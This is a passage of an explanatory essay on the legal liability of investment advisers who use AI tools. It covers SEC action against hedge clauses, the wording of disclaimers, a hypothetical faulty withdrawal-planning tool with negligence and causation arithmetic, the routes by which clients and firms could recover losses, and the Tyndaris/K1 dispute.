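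This policy has continued since the change of administration in January 2025. The FamilyWealth order came a year later. On October 30, 2026, the SEC announced a settlement with Snowden Capital Advisors, a firm managing about $8.9 billion, over undisclosed conflicts and hedge clauses in its retail agreements. Snowden had adopted a policy against problematic hedge clauses but had not changed its contracts. At the time of the settlement, the Commission had only two members, both Republicans, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

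The SEC has continued to pursue hedge clauses while cutting back elsewhere. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, the lawyer Gerald Hodgkins attributes a drastic decline in enforcement to the agency's decision to prioritize fraud over technical violations. Hedge clause cases may have continued partly because they are easy to prove, with the contract itself providing most of the evidence.

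A firm that adds "we are not liable for errors made by AI tools" to a retail agreement runs a considerable risk of violating the Advisers Act, even if the tools never make a mistake. The 2019 interpretation does not resolve whether the clause would also defeat a client's claim in state court.

### Notices that AI may be inaccurate

Many firms use a milder statement, such as "AI-generated content may be inaccurate," which is true and does not limit anyone's liability. Whether it helps the firm depends on what the firm knows.

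The SEC considers it inadequate to disclose that an adviser "may" have a conflict when the conflict already exists. It cites a federal appeals decision, *Dolphin & Bradbury v. SEC* (2008), that distinguished warning that something might happen from disclosing knowledge that it will. An adviser who has watched a tool miscalculate withdrawals for 7 of 100 test clients knows that it will probably do so again. A notice that the tool "may be inaccurate" then conceals errors the firm has already found.

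If the firm has never tested the tool, the notice is more honest but still gives the client very little information. She cannot tell whether to expect one wrong answer in ten or one in a million, or whether a mistake would cost her $20 or her house. She might also assume that a professional firm has checked. A more useful notice, which only a firm that has tested the tool can write, would be something like "Software drafts your withdrawal plan. In our March tests it made tax mistakes in 2 of 100 plans, so a planner checks every plan before you receive it."

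Some notices also tell the reader to verify the output. A retiree who pays an adviser is paying the adviser to do that, though the instruction is sensible for someone using a free chatbot. Brokers' disclaimers about customers' own AI agents are easier to defend, since those brokers usually have not undertaken to give advice.

The same warning has a different effect when a vendor gives it to an adviser. Courts generally enforce liability limits between two businesses, and the warning is evidence that the adviser knew about the risk when she passed the output to her clients.

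### A withdrawal plan that goes wrong

To recover damages, a client normally has to prove that the adviser owed her a duty and breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and how large the loss was. A hypothetical case shows where a claim over AI is likely to fail.

An advisory firm uses a vendor's AI tool to write yearly plans for 200 retired clients, showing how much to withdraw from each account and when. Some of these clients have inherited a retirement account. Under US tax law, many heirs must empty the account within ten years, and if the original owner had begun required withdrawals, they must also withdraw a minimum amount every year. After an update, the tool produces plans for 14 clients that omit the yearly minimum and have them wait to withdraw. Each should have withdrawn $24,000. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finds the omission before the firm does and charges 25 percent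 of the missing amount, which is $6,000 per client and $84,000 in total.

Duty is easy to establish. The clients pay a continuing fee, and the plans determine which investments they sell. The firm has taken on the job, regardless of the software it uses. The SEC also expects an adviser in a continuing relationship to respond to changes in the law, and gives a change in tax law as an example of an event that could require a new inquiry into a client's circumstances.

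**Breach.** This example assumes that the vendor announced the update and that the firm sent out the new plans without reading them or testing the tool. If the firm had tested 40 independently drawn cases with the same 7 percent error rate, it would have had about a 94.5 percent chance (1 − 0.93⁴⁰) of encountering at least one error. At five minutes a plan and $100 an hour, the review would have cost about $333.

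Judges sometimes assess carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it would probably prevent, a method Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. If an update contains this fault, the 40 tests save the clients an average of 0.945 × $84,000, or about $79,400. The tests are therefore worth their $333 cost if more than about one update in 240 has a fault of this kind. An adviser who knows that a vendor has just replaced the model could hardly assume a lower risk.

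The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes the mistake. If she notices only half of such errors, the chance of finding one falls to 76 percent. The firm needs a reviewer who knows the rules on inherited accounts, and it should include some of these accounts in the test cases.

To prove causation, the clients have to show that they probably would have avoided the loss if the firm had tested the tool. Testing would have had a 94.5 percent chance of finding an error, which is most of what they need to show. They must also show that the firm would have acted on the error before the deadline for withdrawals. The firm could reply that it would have ignored the result, as Two Sigma ignored known weaknesses in its models for years, but few defendants would want to argue that they would have been careless about the result as well as the testing.

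Each client's own conduct also affects the claim. One of the 14 may have ignored the plan, or had an accountant who gave her the same wrong advice. Another may have given the firm the wrong date for her father's death, and the yearly minimum depends on that date. The SEC generally lets advisers rely on what clients tell them about their finances, and a client who gave the wrong date would have trouble blaming the tool. If these two clients are excluded, the claim falls from $84,000 to $72,000.

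The clients will also need evidence of what the tool did. A court may want to know whether the earlier version would have produced the right plan, but the vendor may no longer run it. A firm that keeps the tool's output, the client data it used and the version number can settle the question quickly. Some firms may be reluctant to keep these records because they might help the client more than the firm. However, an adviser that cannot explain its own advice will be less convincing in court.

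The clients can each claim the $6,000 charge as a loss, but not the ordinary income tax on the $24,000, which they would have owed anyway. The charge falls to 10 percent if the client makes up the withdrawal in time, and the IRS can waive it for a reasonable error. At 10 percent, the 14 clients would have paid a total of $33,600 instead of $84,000. If the firm had discovered the mistake in time and kept quiet, as AXA Rosenberg did with its coding error, the clients could attribute the additional $50,400 to its silence, whether or not the original mistake was careless.

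### Rarer errors and hidden ones

The claim becomes much weaker if the update affects fewer people.

| Clients affected, out of 200 | Total loss | Chance that 40 tests find at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $84,000 | 94.5% |
| 4 | $24,000 | 55.4% |
| 3 | $18,000 | 45.4% |
| 1 | $6,000 | 18.2% |

In most civil cases, a claimant has to prove that a claim is more likely true than not. On these figures, clients could recover everything if four were affected and nothing if three were, although the firm behaved equally badly in both cases. Drawing the 40 cases from the firm's own 200 files slightly raises the chance of finding an error, but with three affected clients it is still only 49 percent. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery, but courts have seldom applied that idea to financial losses.

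The result also depends on how many tests a careful firm would have run. With four affected clients, 20 tests would have had only a 33 percent chance of finding an error. Expert witnesses would argue over whether the firm should have run 20 tests or 40, and the answer could decide the case.

Under trust law, once a beneficiary proves a breach and a related loss, many courts require the trustee to show that the loss would have happened anyway. A federal appeals court applied this approach to a pension plan in *Brotherston v. Putnam* (2018), though other courts have left the burden on the person suing. Shifting the burden makes particular sense for untested AI, because the firm's failure to test is why nobody knows what a test would have found. But a client suing an ordinary advisory firm cannot count on a court to shift the burden.

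If the error affected only one client, the firm may not have been careless. To have a 95 percent chance of finding an error that affects one client in 200, the firm would have to run 598 random tests, three times its number of clients. Reading every plan would be simpler, and would take about 17 hours and cost $1,667. Spending that to avoid a $6,000 loss is worthwhile only if at least 28 percent of updates contain such an error. It would be easier to justify if a mistake could cause a client to lose her home, or if the planner would catch other errors at the same time.

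Now suppose only the vendor could have found the fault. At busy times, the tool switches to an older model that handles inherited accounts badly, and the vendor has not told its customers. All 14 faulty plans came from one busy night in January. The firm could have run its 40 tests on a quiet afternoon and seen no errors. Its failure to test was still careless, but it did not cause the loss, so a claim based on that failure should not succeed.

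The clients would do better to argue instead that the firm breached its duty by sending out plans that no planner had read. The cause of the fault was hidden inside the vendor's system, but a planner who read any of the bad plans would have seen an inherited account with no withdrawal. Reading the plans would therefore have prevented the loss, whatever caused the fault.

If even a competent planner could not have recognized the mistake, the clients' only remaining argument is the broadest one, that the firm should not have used the tool for this job. Causation is then fairly easy to prove, since a planner working without the tool would probably have applied the rule correctly. Breach is harder to prove, because the clients have to persuade a court that a careful firm would have refused to use a tool whose failures it could not assess, even though the tool might have made fewer mistakes overall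 than the planners it replaced.

### Who can sue, and for what

A client cannot use the federal fiduciary duty to recover her $6,000. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder of a real estate trust sued its adviser for allegedly charging excessive fees and selling the trust inferior investments. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that section 206 of the Advisers Act gives clients no right to sue for damages. It allowed only a claim under section 215, which lets a client ask a court to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and return what she paid, minus the value of what she received. The Court excluded compensation for a fall in the value of her investments.

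If a retiree paid the firm $4,000 for the year and received services worth $3,000, she could recover at most $1,000 under this claim. She would first have to show that the contract itself was unlawful or that carrying it out violated the Act, and one bad withdrawal plan might not be enough to show either.

She would therefore rely mainly on state law, suing for negligence, breach of fiduciary duty or breach of contract. Stoll Berne's *Registered Investment Advisers Sanctioned for Unlawful Attempts to Limit Liability to Investors* explains, using Oregon as its example, that clients may have state-law claims despite a hedge clause. Federal securities law also allows private suits for fraud, but the client must prove intent or recklessness, so an honest but careless adviser would not be liable.

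Many of these claims never reach court, because brokerage customers usually have to take disputes to FINRA arbitration and many advisory contracts also require private arbitration. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but the filing fees and the cost of an AI expert could easily exceed $6,000. The 14 retirees would want to share those costs, but some contracts forbid group claims. Arbitrators often give no detailed reasons, and their decisions do not bind later cases, so years of disputes over AI could produce little law on it.

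The SEC does not need to prove any loss. It could act against the firm for lacking adequate procedures for testing the tool, even if the IRS had waived every charge. But an SEC case does not always compensate clients. The penalties in the FamilyWealth order go to the US Treasury, while the $364,590 that Snowden agreed to pay is intended for affected clients, as Morrison Foerster reports. The SEC is also unlikely to use its limited resources on an $84,000 mistake unless it is part of something bigger.

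### Recovering the money from the vendor

A firm that compensates its clients will want to recover the money from the vendor. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, say $12,000, the firm would bear the other $72,000 of an $84,000 loss. The cap is least fair when only the vendor could have found the fault, because the company best able to prevent the loss then bears only a seventh of it. Before signing, a firm could ask for a higher cap on losses caused by undisclosed changes to the model. It should also check its professional insurance, since some insurers have sought to exclude claims involving AI.

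The clients have no contract with the vendor. Their best claim against it may be negligent misrepresentation, which in many states covers financial loss caused by information that a business carelessly supplies for others to rely on. The claim generally protects a limited group whom the supplier intended the information to reach. The retirees could argue that the vendor built the tool to write plans for people like them. The vendor would reply that it supplied software to a professional who was supposed to check the results.

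Clients in the European Union might expect more from the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and does not require victims to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. These rules would solve several of the retirees' problems.

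But the directive compensates only injury, damaged property and lost data. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal rules, specify that purely financial loss does not trigger liability. A retiree could claim the cost of restoring personal tax records that a faulty update destroyed, but not a tax penalty that resulted from bad advice. National contract and negligence law may still cover that loss.

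The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made some of those national claims easier. It would have let courts presume in some circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

### Claims over AI so far

The best-known cases about AI in investment management have concerned what firms said about their systems. In March 2024, the SEC settled with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false or misleading claims about their use of AI. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. According to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Prunes Use of Hedge Clauses*, it also used a hedge clause that purported to free it from "any claim or demand" on any legal theory. The settlement did not decide whether the firm's advice was careless.

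An earlier private dispute in London more closely resembled the situation of a firm using a vendor's AI. Tyndaris, an investment manager, used a system called K1 to trade for a company owned by the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan. An Austrian company had built K1 to predict market sentiment from news and social media. Li's company withdrew after a series of losses, including more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's company counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. A High Court ruling in 2020 dealt only with a procedural question about costs.

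Li's company based its claim on misrepresentation, which avoids much of the difficulty in the retirees' case. It had to show that Tyndaris had made false statements about K1 and that the company had relied on them when it invested. It did not need to establish how many tests a careful manager would have run or what they would have found. The retirees could bring a similar claim only if their firm had made false statements about its planning tool, and they would have little basis for one if the firm had never mentioned the tool to them.
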